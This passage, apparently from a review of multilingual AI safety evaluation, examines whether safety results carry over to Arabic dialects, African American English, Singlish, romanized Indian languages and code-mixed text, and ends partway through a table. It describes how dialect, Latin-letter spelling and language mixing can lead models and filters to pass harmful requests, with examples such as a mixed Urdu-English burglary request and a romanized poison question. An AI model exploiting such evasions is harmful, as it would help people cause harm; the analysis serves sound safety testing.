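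Whether the gap matters depends on the safety objective. If a developer promises a failure rate below 2%, Qwen 3.8 meets the objective in Standard Arabic, where it failed on 1.4% of all prompts, but misses it in all five dialects, where it failed on 2.5% to 3.6%. Under the abstraction rule, a claim about "Arabic" would be false for this model, and each dialect needs its own line. Karnak misses the objective even in Standard Arabic, so separate lines wouldn't change the verdict, but they would still show a reader in Beirut that her dialect had the highest failure rate.

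The gap also varies by type of harm. Burglary falls under non-violent crimes, where Karnak failed on 23.2% of prompts in Standard Arabic, 23.5% in Saudi and 34.0% in Moroccan. A developer who tested only Saudi would have missed the higher Moroccan rate. For weapons capable of mass harm, Karnak's rate rose from 42.9% in Standard Arabic to between 50.2% and 59.3% in the dialects, while ALLaM's fell from 19.5% to an average of 11.4%. ALLaM, the smallest of the four models, may have failed less often because it understood the dialect requests less well, which would not make it better protected.

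One category can dominate an average. Qwen's failure rate on intellectual property prompts rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. Only 166 of the 8,270 prompts are in that category, but the average weights all eleven categories equally, so it accounts for roughly half or more of Qwen's average rise. This gap would matter to a publisher but much less to the pharmacy in Lahore, even in its own customers' dialects.

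The experiment's main weakness is that a machine wrote the dialect prompts. Native speakers rated 120 of the Egyptian translations and gave them an average of 4.85 out of 5. The lowest-rated criterion, at 4.59, was how authentically Egyptian they were. Abdelnasser and colleagues are still extending that check to the other four dialects, including Moroccan.

### Filters and unfamiliar words

Many products also screen messages with a separate filter, which can fail in a dialect even if the model behind it doesn't. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, had native speakers write 24,051 prompts in Standard Arabic and five dialects and label each one safe or unsafe. They trained filters on most of the prompts and tested them on a held-out fifth. Their best filter had an F1 score of 0.96 in Standard Arabic and 0.85 in Moroccan. F1 penalises both missed harms and false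 alarms, and a perfect filter scores 1. The filter mislabelled 2% of the Standard Arabic prompts and 13% of the Moroccan ones.

The requests differ between varieties, so part of any difference in scores may come from the content. This probably inflates the scores for Palestinian (0.97) and Algerian (0.95). In those two parts of the dataset, every safe prompt is in the adult-content category and every prompt in the other categories is unsafe, so a filter can score well just by recognising the subject. The Standard Arabic, Syrian and Moroccan parts are fairer to compare because each has both safe and unsafe prompts about self-harm, violence and harassment. Syrian scored 0.96, the same as Standard Arabic. For this filter, a developer could reasonably cover Syrian and Standard Arabic in one line of a safety claim, but Moroccan needs its own line.

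A much simpler filter, which weighs only words and short strings of letters, scored 0.93 overall, against 0.95 for the best filter. Vocabulary evidently accounts for most of the filters' performance on this dataset, which may be why they do worse on Moroccan, whose words are more distinctive.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five moderation systems, two of them current multilingual ones, which judge harm by the form of a message. It argues that judging by form leads systems both to flag harmless dialect writing and to miss harm in languages with little training data. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, cites findings from 2017 and 2019 that moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive.

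An entry for a dialect needs two rates, the share of harmful requests the assistant refuses and the share of harmless ones it refuses. The first rate alone can mislead, because an assistant that refuses 98% of harmful requests in Moroccan Arabic might also refuse 30% of ordinary questions. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measures both rates for Arabic models.

Zaghouani and colleagues also tested seven chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 500 harmful prompts spread over the six varieties. Between 0.2% and 4.6% of each model's answers were unsafe. Even the worst model gave only 23 unsafe answers, which is too few to compare six varieties. The result could support a safety claim for "Arabic, six varieties pooled", but it can't show that the models are equally safe in each variety.

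### African American English and Singlish

The evidence on English is harder to interpret. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) report a "dialect jailbreak", where writing in a dialect cuts refusals to nearly zero. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 VL the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. The instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. In other versions, the user wrote in standard English and said he was Black, white or Singaporean.

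Qwen refused nothing. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were "soft", meaning evasions such as asking the user for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 soft refusals to the user who said he was Black. The claim of a jailbreak rests mostly on comparisons with users who stated an identity, but the plain instruction in standard English is a better baseline. It drew 95 soft refusals, compared with 116 for African American English and 16 for Singlish.

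The fall for Singlish is large, but it doesn't show that Singlish speakers can get harmful help more easily. Most of the sentence openings were harmless, and an assistant that asks for the full prompt has probably misunderstood the task. Only the instruction was in dialect, and each dialect had a single wording. The Singlish one began "Eh, I need help with this leh," and another wording might have given quite a different count. On this evidence, a developer who has tested only standard English should list both dialects as inferred, though that inference would be hard to justify.

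### Formal tests and casual messages

Haq and Saldías's dialect instructions also differ from the standard one in register. The African American English version opens with "Yo", while the standard version is a neutral request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dialect from that of casual writing. In Arabic, switching from the standard language to a dialect normally means switching to a casual register too. The translation instructions in the *SalamahBench* experiment were to keep the original's tone, so a stiffly worded test prompt probably stayed stiff in Moroccan Arabic. We therefore can't tell from those results how the models would treat the messages that people in Casablanca actually send.

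The clearest evidence on register is still the gap between formal and colloquial prompts in the Indonesian test that Mustafa and Wu describe. That gap justifies listing casual writing separately for Indonesian. One language is a weak basis for a general rule, but it gives developers reason to be suspicious of a test that contains only formal prompts.

Tests written in careful prose may be common. Of the 37 benchmarks Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only 8 consist entirely of prompts by native writers. The others rely at least partly on translated or machine-written text, and even native writers may write carefully when paid to produce test prompts.

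Test makers sometimes tidy up casual writing on purpose. Chua, Tan and colleagues (*Lost in Localization*, 2025) built a Singlish test of 1,341 examples, partly from comments on local web forums. They rewrote some as instruction-style queries, to suit safety models that expect a conversation, and kept others as posted. This is sensible as long as the coverage statement distinguishes the two, since a rewritten comment tests Singlish words inside an orderly request. Thirteen safety filters performed much worse on this data, but the test had no standard English version of the same examples, so the size of the Singlish effect is unknown.

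*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports Cantonese and Mandarin as separate languages. In both, models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions. This suggests a shared weakness but doesn't show how much safety differs between the two. The Arabic and English experiments are even weaker evidence about Bavarian or Swiss German. A developer who has tested only standard German should mark both as inferred or exclude them.

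### When the grader is the problem

A safety gap between dialects can also come from the grader. If an automated judge misreads Moroccan Arabic, it may mark harmful answers as safe or safe answers as harmful, and the model will look safer or less safe than it is.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) had three small models rate how toxic the same statements were in 60 varieties from ten groups of related languages. Machine translation or software produced most of the dialect versions. The models scored 96.2% on average for "dialectal consistency", with a low of 91.8%, but their ratings matched human ratings only 49% of the time.

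The consistency score can overstate how consistently a judge rates statements across the standard form and a dialect. Faisal and colleagues calculate it by comparing the judge's accuracy in each. Suppose a judge rates 50 of 100 statements correctly in standard Finnish and only the other 50 correctly in a Finnish dialect. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so it gets a perfect consistency score even though it rated no statement correctly in both forms. It would be more useful to report how often the judge gives a statement the same rating in both forms.

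Newer graders can give conflicting results on whether a dialect gap exists. For the same Qwen 3.8 answers, the grader Llama Guard 4 rated 0.3% unsafe for Standard Arabic prompts and 3.0% for Moroccan ones, while PolyGuard rated 1.0% and 0.5% unsafe. To check the graders, Abdelnasser and colleagues had human experts label 1,440 answers from the three Arabic models. Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of the answers that the experts considered unsafe, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% and PolyGuard 6.7%, so PolyGuard's low figure for Moroccan is weak evidence of safety. However, the experts considered about a fifth of the answers that Qwen3Guard flagged to be safe. A gap of one or two points is therefore convincing only if the grader makes such errors equally often in both varieties.

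The human labels also showed that 98.5% of the answers were in Standard Arabic, whichever variety the prompt was in. Qwen3Guard's errors on dialect answers therefore can't explain much of the gap. For the same reason, its 84.7% agreement with the experts is weak evidence of how it would grade an answer in Moroccan Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues call this unstudied, and it will matter more as models start to reply in dialect.

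Agreement between model graders and humans varies a lot across studies. Zaghouani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade seven chat models. It agreed with a human on 77.7% of 242 answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.44), so they consider their unsafe rates conservative. The three models that Chua and colleagues chose to label Singlish scored between 0.68 and 0.72 against people fluent in it, on only 50 examples. An entry for a dialect should name the grader and report its agreement with native speakers of that dialect.

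### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would separate dialect from register and avoid translation. For Urdu, evaluators could describe each request in outline, such as "someone wants to open a neighbour's lock without being noticed", and ask several native writers to type it in three forms:

- formal Urdu
- casual Urdu, as people write it in Lahore
- casual Deccani, as people write it in Hyderabad

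All three forms would use the Arabic script and no English words except established loanwords. Comparing the first two would show the effect of register, and comparing the last two would show the effect of dialect. Arabic has no natural middle form, so developers testing in Arabic may have to measure the two effects together.

Each harmful request would need a harmless counterpart on the same subject. People who can read all three forms would grade the answers without knowing which form each request took.

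The number of requests needed depends on how large a gap the developer will accept. If it will accept two percentage points, and two forms of a request lead to different outcomes 3% of the time, about 1,150 requests would measure the gap to within one point either way, and a model with no real gap would nearly always pass. With three forms of each request, the test needs 3,450 harmful prompts, plus the harmless ones. Because the Arabic gap differed so much between models, the developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, but it could reuse the prompts.

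If the system fails more often on casual Urdu than on formal Urdu, and no more often on Deccani than on casual Urdu, the coverage statement needs a line for casual writing, which can also cover Deccani. If it fails more often only on Deccani, Deccani needs its own line, and formal and casual Urdu can share one.

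## Does safety evidence carry over to romanized text?

The proposed Urdu experiment keeps every prompt in the Arabic script, so it doesn't cover the romanized Urdu that many speakers type. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) reports that all participants in its workshops in Pakistan for a menstrual-health chatbot avoided the Urdu script in everyday messages because Latin letters were more convenient. A developer who has tested only the Arabic script needs to know whether the results also hold for romanized messages.

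### Why the script changes the input

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary that developers build from strings common in their training text. A common English word such as "neighbour" may be a single token, while *parosi* may be split into *par* and *osi*, which also occur in unrelated words. The burglary request in the Arabic script and the same request in Latin letters probably have no tokens in common. If the model learned to refuse one, what it learned carries over to the other only through any connections it formed in training between the two spellings.

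Models have had little romanized text from which to learn those connections. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released a training collection of about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages. Romanized text makes up 225 billion of these tokens (8%) and covers twelve of the languages. Software produced all of the romanized text from machine translations of English documents. The paper's comparison of earlier collections lists FineWeb2, a large public set of web text, as having no romanized Indian text.

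The number of tokens seems to matter less. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that, with a vocabulary built for Indian scripts, romanized text takes 1.84 times as many tokens per word as native-script text across eight languages. The effect can reverse with English-centred vocabularies. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a project in which romanizing Indian languages cut the count by a factor of two to four. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models recognise the same name in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The difference in token counts did not predict which names caused problems.

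A model can learn a language almost as well from romanized text as from its native script. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026), single-language models trained entirely on romanized text scored on average only 0.5% to 1.3% below models trained on the native script. But most chat assistants learned languages with non-Latin scripts mainly in those scripts. In a small Llama model, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found largely separate internal features for the native and romanized forms of a language, well beyond the layers that first process the tokens. *RomanLens* (2025) found some connection between the forms, since romanized versions of words appear in a model's late layers before it outputs them in native script. Neither result shows whether a refusal learned in one script carries over to the other.

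### Regular spelling and everyday spelling

Software that romanizes text by a fixed scheme (systematic transliteration) usually keeps more of the original's distinctions than people typing by ear (informal romanization). A systematic scheme keeps the Urdu words *tālā* ("lock"), *talā* ("fried") and *ṭālā* ("put off") apart. Someone texting a friend may type all three as *tala* and rely on the friend to work out which is meant. In *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali*, Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues (2025) attribute informal romanization partly to keyboards. Devanagari has 47 basic letters, plus vowel marks and combined forms, while a standard keyboard has 26 letter keys. People also drop vowels and simplify consonants.

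Researchers often test systematic romanization because software can produce it in bulk, but the choice of scheme affects the result. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) compared three schemes on Bangla (Bengali), measuring how well models translated or standardised dialect text. Romanizing the input lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 4.2 to 8.9 points, depending on the scheme, on a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text. A coverage statement should therefore name the scheme, for instance in the method field of a language tag.

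### A health triage service in India

The most useful evidence on real messages comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a study done with a nonprofit in India that takes questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp. Human annotators labelled a sample of 3,153 messages in English, five Indian languages and Nepali as "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". Eight models then sorted the messages, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages.

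Romanized messages made up 56% of the sample. The table shows the romanized share for each language and how much the scores of two of the models fell when messages were in Latin letters. The score, from 0 to 100, is weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label in proportion to how common the label is.

| Language | Messages | In Latin letters | GPT-4o: fall | Qwen3-80B: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
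| Hindi | 860 | 82% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Telugu | 523 | 73% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| Punjabi | 356 | 64% | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| Kannada | 463 | 45% | 2.8 | 22.3 |
| Nepali | 212 | 41% | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| Marathi | 418 | 39% | 3.7 | 11.5 |

Khullar and colleagues put the share of Hindi in Latin letters at 83%, but their counts, 702 of 860, come to 82%. Gharami and colleagues cite a 2014 study of social media in which 93% of posts by native Hindi speakers were in Latin letters. That study looked at content mixing Hindi and English, where one would expect more Latin letters. Within this single health service, the share ranges from about two in five for Marathi to four in five for Hindi, so a national average would be a poor estimate for any one language.

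Every model scored lowest on romanized messages. Khullar and colleagues found an average penalty of 8.6%, with the largest gap, 24 points, in Nepali. For the five stronger models, the average loss from native script to Latin letters was between 1 and 8 points. The researchers also estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the nonprofit, multiplying the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014 by 56% and then by 8.6%. This calculation assumes that everyone reached sent one message for a model to triage and treats a fall in F1 as a rise in the error rate, so the total is only a rough guide to scale.

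People choose their own script, so the romanized messages might have been harder to classify for other reasons. To check, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts, which doctors had already sorted by urgency, into both scripts for all six languages. Five models still scored 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters, even though the content was the same. GPT-4o's romanized spelling may be tidier than real users' spelling, so this test could understate the effect of real typing.

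On the real messages, the main change with romanized text was that the four best models chose "insufficient information" more often. They correctly labelled 83.4% of non-emergencies in native script but only 67.4% in Latin letters, and most of the difference was messages they labelled "insufficient information". They recognised emergencies at similar rates, 66.8% in native script and 65.4% in Latin letters. They were less likely to call a romanized emergency a non-emergency (15.3%, against 21.2% in native script) but more likely to label it "insufficient information" (19.4%, against 11.9%). How dangerous that label is depends on what happens next. If a nurse follows up on every unclear message, the result is some delay and extra work, but if a chatbot asks for more detail and the mother gives up, nobody deals with the emergency.

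### Understanding a message and acting on it

One user wrote, in romanized Hindi, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month. GPT-4o's explanation correctly described the message as a general question about the eighth month, but GPT-4o labeled it "insufficient information". A Marathi message in native script asking nearly the same thing got the label "non-emergency".

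Khullar and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-32B had understood the messages it triaged wrongly. They had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning Qwen wrote before each label and judge whether it captured the message. On the translated health prompts, Qwen had understood the message in 92% of its romanized Hindi errors. In Kannada and Telugu the figure was about 31%, so most errors there began with a misreading.

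Some of the gap remains even when the model understands both versions. Across 1,527 such pairs, Qwen scored 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in Latin letters. Its score fell by 11.2 points in Kannada and 8.9 in Marathi but rose slightly in Punjabi. These results rest on one model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its label. Still, they are a reason not to accept a good reading-comprehension score in romanized Hindi as evidence that an assistant will act safely on it.

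### The same harmful prompt in three forms

Triage errors don't show whether an assistant would help with a burglary. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. It uses 10,245 Bangla prompts from six existing datasets, with each prompt labelled safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The researchers produced three versions of every prompt: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Six models labelled all three versions of 2,049 test prompts, of which 1,351 were unsafe.

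The two main measures are macro-F1 and the unsafe-as-safe rate. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels, so mistakes on a rare label count as much as mistakes on a common one. The unsafe-as-safe rate is the share of the 1,351 unsafe prompts that a model labels safe, which a filter using that model would let through. Mean macro-F1 fell from 38.4 in Bangla script to 30.7 in Latin letters (7.8 points before rounding), and the mean unsafe-as-safe rate rose from 47.0% to 63.4%.

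The table gives that rate for each model. Its last two columns show the share of harmful and severe requests that the models helped with in a separate test, where they answered the prompts instead of labelling them.

| Model | Unsafe labelled safe: Bangla script | Unsafe labelled safe: Latin letters | Helped: Bangla script | Helped: Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
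| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 61.2% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | 24.3% | 29.6% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Mean | 47.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 34.0% |

Command A+, from Cohere, accounts for much of the average change. Averaged over the other models, the unsafe-as-safe rate rises from 46.6% to 58.6% on romanized text, and macro-F1 falls by 5.3 points instead of 7.8. Gemma 4 hardly changed on either measure, so a developer using it could reasonably put both scripts in one entry for Bangla.

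Four models helped with harmful requests more often when the requests were romanized, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla, helped much less often, probably because they couldn't follow the requests, so the average across models did not rise. Their rate of appropriate answers to merely offensive prompts, which usually deserve a useful reply, also fell, from 71.0% to 25.2% for Command A+ and from 75.8% to 32.8% for TigerLLM. These two models are safer in Latin letters only by accident, and a later version that understands romanized Bangla better could lose that protection.

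In one worrying example, GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox in the garden when the question was in Bangla script, but gave a quantity when the same question was in Latin letters.

The size of these changes is less certain than their direction. The two models that first graded the answers agreed on whether an assistant had complied in only 48% of cases, and a third model settled most answers. Fixed rules assigned labels based on the original datasets' categories, and nobody checked the labels individually, so some of the 47% may be prompts a reasonable person would also call safe. Labeling errors affect the comparison between scripts much less, because every version of a prompt has the same label. Software generated the romanized prompts, and nobody checked them by hand.

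The mixed-language version had a smaller effect. Mean macro-F1 fell by 2.4 points, and the unsafe-as-safe rate rose from 47.0% to 49.1%. Still, five of the six models called the mixed version of a request for help disposing of a corpse safe, although all six had flagged it in Bangla script. Kabir and colleagues created the mixed version by replacing about 40% of the words with words from a machine translation, without adjusting the grammar. They kept the Bangla words in Bangla script, so none of the mixed prompts resembles a message that uses Latin letters for both Bangla and English.

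### Filters trained in one script

Separate safety filters also had difficulty with romanized text. PolyGuard let through 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters. For IndicGuard, a filter for Indian languages, the share rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Llama Guard 3 let through fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters, 51.8% compared with 57.3%, but the share of safe prompts it flagged rose from 1.0% to 19.8%.

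Kabir and colleagues also trained a small filter, and its results are the most direct evidence that safety learned in one script can fail to carry over to another. Trained only on Bangla script, the filter had a macro-F1 of 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on Latin letters. Trained only on Latin letters, it scored 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script. Trained on all three versions, it scored at least 84.4 on each. Training on all three may work less well outside the test, because the same software romanized the training and test prompts. Also, 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are customer complaints built from templates, which a filter can learn to recognise.

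### Newer models

It is hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking because none of these studies gave the same romanized safety test to successive models from one developer. Kabir and colleagues used the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna only as graders. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tested models on turning questions into database queries, found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost less accuracy on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, than on average across five Indian languages in their own scripts. The English words in Hinglish probably help when the database is in English.

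*The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write, rather than read, romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, using 142 English examples. GPT-5.5 produced no invalid answers in Hindi or Telugu and two in Kannada, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced none in Hindi, four in Telugu and five in Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, used native script in 24 of its Telugu answers. Newer models seem to handle romanized Hindi well and other languages less reliably, which is a reason not to generalise from Hindi.

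Automatic scoring can miss the remaining differences. On a sample of answers, native speakers gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.73 out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 9.30, but the two models scored almost the same on an automatic similarity measure over the whole set. Safety graders therefore need to be checked against native speakers on replies in Latin letters, just as they do on replies in dialect.

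### Converting messages back

A developer might avoid the problem by converting romanized messages to native script before the model processes them. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o do this with the health messages. GPT-4o's triage score then rose from 75.9 to 80.1, above the 78.5 it scored on messages that users had typed in native script. Qwen3-80B's score on the converted messages rose from 70.5 to 78.0, close to its native-script score of 78.2.

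Combining conversion to native script with step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt, and running it on every message, raised GPT-4o's overall score on romanized messages but cut the share of emergencies it caught from 64.3% to 51.7%. The share also fell for messages already in native script, from 60.6% to 53.9%, so the change of script can't be the only cause. Using the combined prompt only on messages that GPT-4o had first labelled "insufficient information" worked better. GPT-4o then caught 69.3% of romanized emergencies, but it did not recheck emergencies it had first labelled non-emergencies.

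Conversion by fixed rules did much worse. When Jawad and colleagues used rules to convert their romanized Bangla text back to Bangla script, Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.6, compared with 57.8 on the romanized text and 62.1 on the original script. Fixed rules can't determine whether *tala* means a lock or something fried, but a language model can often infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. A conversion error may also turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a developer who relies on conversion has to run safety tests through the converter.

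### Whose writing decides the scripts

The gap was negligible for Gemma 4 but large for Command A+, so an entry should specify the script and, for Latin letters, whether people or software produced the spelling.

A safety claim about ordinary use should have an entry for each script that users actually write in. A developer can truthfully write "Hindi, Devanagari: tested", but at the Indian health service that entry would cover only 18% of the Hindi messages. The service could easily find this gap between the design domain and the target domain by using a program to count the letters from each script in a sample of its messages. A company that runs its own assistant can do the same with its logs. A developer whose model others download has no such logs, so it should at least mark Latin letters as untested for every language whose speakers commonly use them.

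Few people write Chinese messages in Latin letters, because phones convert what they type into characters, so a safety claim about ordinary use could probably leave out romanized Chinese. *TokSuite* (2025) found that models lost on average 60% of their accuracy on romanized Chinese relative to the usual script, so they still understood some of it. Because an attacker could exploit that understanding, a claim about misuse would probably have to cover romanized Chinese, however rarely people use it.

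If a developer had only evidence like the Bangla experiment's, its entries for ordinary use would be:

- Bangla, Bangla script: tested
- Bangla, Latin letters, spelling by software: tested
- Bangla, Latin letters, as people type it: inferred from the software spelling
- Bangla mixed with English, all in Latin letters: not tested

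## Does safety evidence carry over to mixed-language text?

A developer could truthfully write "English and Hindi: tested" after running a thousand prompts in English and another thousand in Hindi, without testing a sentence that uses both. A reader in Delhi who types *mujhe yeh form submit karna hai* ("I need to submit this form") can't tell whether that entry covers her. Results for messages that mix Urdu and English show that an assistant can handle a mixture worse than it handles either language alone.

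### Three kinds of mixing

People can change language at three places:

- Between sentences: *Riya, mujhe abhi ghar jana hai yaar. Call me later.* ("Riya, I have to go home now, mate. Call me later.")
- Within a sentence: *Riya, please mujhe batao ki yeh form kaise submit karun.* ("Riya, please tell me how to submit this form.")
- Within a word: *problem-um*, an English noun with a Tamil ending, which appears in a test by Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*.

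Text that switches languages only between sentences is probably the easiest mixed-language text for a safety filter, because the filter could judge each sentence separately. When languages mix within a sentence, the grammar may come from Hindi and the key nouns from English, so understanding it requires both languages. A mixed word such as *problem-um* may not appear in either language's word list.

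A name borrowed from another language doesn't make a sentence mixed-language. Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, give the example "Bhartiya Janta Party won the 2019 general elections", an English sentence about a party with a Hindi name.

### Putting a number on the mixture

The most popular measure is the Code-Mixing Index (CMI). It starts from the words that belong to some language, leaving out neutral items such as names and hashtags, and gives the percentage that are not in the main language:

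CMI = 100 × (1 − word count of the largest language ÷ number of words that belong to a language)

Of the ten words in the message about the form, six are Hindi, three are English (*please*, *form*, *submit*) and one is neutral (*Riya*). The code-mixing index (CMI) excludes the neutral word, so the message scores 100 × (1 − 6/9), or 33.3. Text in one language scores 0. Text in two languages can score at most 50, when each language supplies half the non-neutral words.

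Like the other message, the message about going home has one name, six Hindi words and three English words, so its CMI is also 33.3. But it changes language once, while the other message changes five times. The switch-point fraction reflects this difference because it divides the number of language changes between neighbouring words by the number of places where a change could occur. Without the name, each message has nine words, so it could change language in eight places.

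| Message | CMI | Switches | Switch-point fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mujhe abhi ghar jana hai yaar. Call me later* | 33.3 | 1 | 12.5% |
| *please mujhe batao ki yeh form kaise submit karun* | 33.3 | 5 | 62.5% |

The same thing happens in whole datasets. *CoVoSwitch* (2024) describes a collection of artificial mixed text that has a CMI of about 33 but relatively few switches for that much mixing, because its makers replaced whole phrases instead of single words.

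Neither measure records which words the writer switched. The mixed form of the burglary request, *Main raat ko neighbour ka lock kaise break karun ke kisi ko pata na chale?*, has 12 Urdu words and 3 English ones, for a CMI of 20. So does this version:

*Bro please, main raat ko parosi ka tala kaise torun ke pata na chale, okay?*

The English words here are only padding, and everything about the crime is in Urdu. A filter that works well in English but poorly in Urdu might catch the first version and miss the second.

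### One name, several formulas

A developer who reports a CMI also has to say how it calculated it. Gambäck and Das (2016) proposed a measure for whole collections of text in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*. According to Srivastava and Singh, this version adds the rate of switching, with weights that the user chooses. *Multilingual Transfer Learning for Code-Switched Language and Speech Neural Modeling* (2021) gives another formula, also called CMI, that adds the number of switches to the number of words outside the main language. By that formula, the mixed burglary request scores (3 + 6) ÷ 15, or 60 on the same scale, three times its basic CMI. Srivastava and Singh report a score of 75.76 for their own Hindi–English dataset, which the basic formula can't produce for two languages.

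Every version also depends on labelling the language of each word. Srivastava and Singh compared five language-identification tools with a human labeller on one Hindi–English sentence. The person labelled nine words Hindi and eight English, which gives a CMI of 47. One tool labelled every word English, which gives a CMI of 0. Those tools are at least five years old, but spelling by ear, such as *say* for the Hindi *se*, is still likely to cause mistakes.

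Asking people to judge the overall amount of mixing doesn't solve the problem, because they can disagree widely. When three bilingual raters scored sentences from 0 to 10 for degree of mixing, one sentence with a Code-Mixing Index (CMI) of 0 received a 0, a 1 and a 9.

### Signs of suicide risk in Roman Urdu

In *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) compared messages in English, in romanized Urdu, and in romanized Urdu with some English words. They prepared 400 concerning messages, each in all three forms, with 100 in each of four categories: passive suicidal ideation (a wish not to be alive, without a plan), psychological distress, threats, and emotional manipulation. They used software to help write the messages, and three bilingual speakers reviewed them all.

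Seven models then read each message and answered YES or NO on whether it contained a safety risk. The instructions explicitly included indirect signs of suicidal thinking. The table gives the share of suicidal messages that each model detected.

| Model | English | Romanized Urdu | Romanized Urdu with English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 91% | 81% |
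| GPT-4o Mini | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 97% | 88% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 53% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 77% | 59% |

Every model did worst on the mixture, scoring 7 to 23 points lower than on romanized Urdu alone. Grok 4 Fast's detection rate was 97% in English, 88% in romanized Urdu and 69% on the mixture. A developer who had tested only the two languages separately might have expected about 90% on the mixture. For these models, readers can infer little about the mixture from a coverage statement that lists the two languages.

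GPT-4o Mini's result fell least, from 96% in English to 89% in the mixture, and it was the only one of the seven models whose drop was within the range of chance. Jamil and Rafi conclude that reasoning models are more robust, but the reasoning version of Grok lost 28 points, compared with 34 for the non-reasoning version. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Results across all four categories are less consistent. In Jamil and Rafi's table, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4 Fast scored slightly higher in romanized Urdu than in English, although they write that detection was always highest in English. Detection fell by clearly more than chance from English to the mixture only for Claude Haiku 4.5 (40% to 17%) and Grok 4.1 Fast (65% to 52%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 45% to 39%, and the averages imply that suicidal messages account for the whole drop. In the other three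 categories, it detected only about 30% of messages in both English and the mixture. Some of those messages are hard to call risky in any language, such as one about a person who presents disagreement as unnecessary drama.

The experiment also contains no harmless messages, so a model that answered YES to everything would score 100%, and GPT-4o Mini's good results may partly reflect a tendency to answer YES. Some of the gap between the forms may come from differences in wording rather than language. For example, one message reads in English "I feel like I am just waiting rather than living." The romanized Urdu version keeps that structure, but the mixed version says roughly "I'm not living, I'm just waiting."

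Jamil and Rafi did not measure the CMI of their messages, but counting the words in the four mixed examples they print gives scores of 8, 18, 33 and 36. The suicidal message scores lowest, with *wait* as its only English word. One example can't establish the level for the whole category, but it shows that at least one of the mixed messages had very little English.

### Accuracy at three levels of mixing

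Setting a threshold requires results at several levels of mixing, and *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing them. The researchers took 100 English items for each of seven tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and toxicity detection, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 replace English words with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil equivalents. They made versions at nominal levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, all in Latin letters. At 25% only task-related terms change, and at 75% most of the sentence structure also comes from the Indian language.

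The table shows the average accuracy of six of the 19 models across the seven tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
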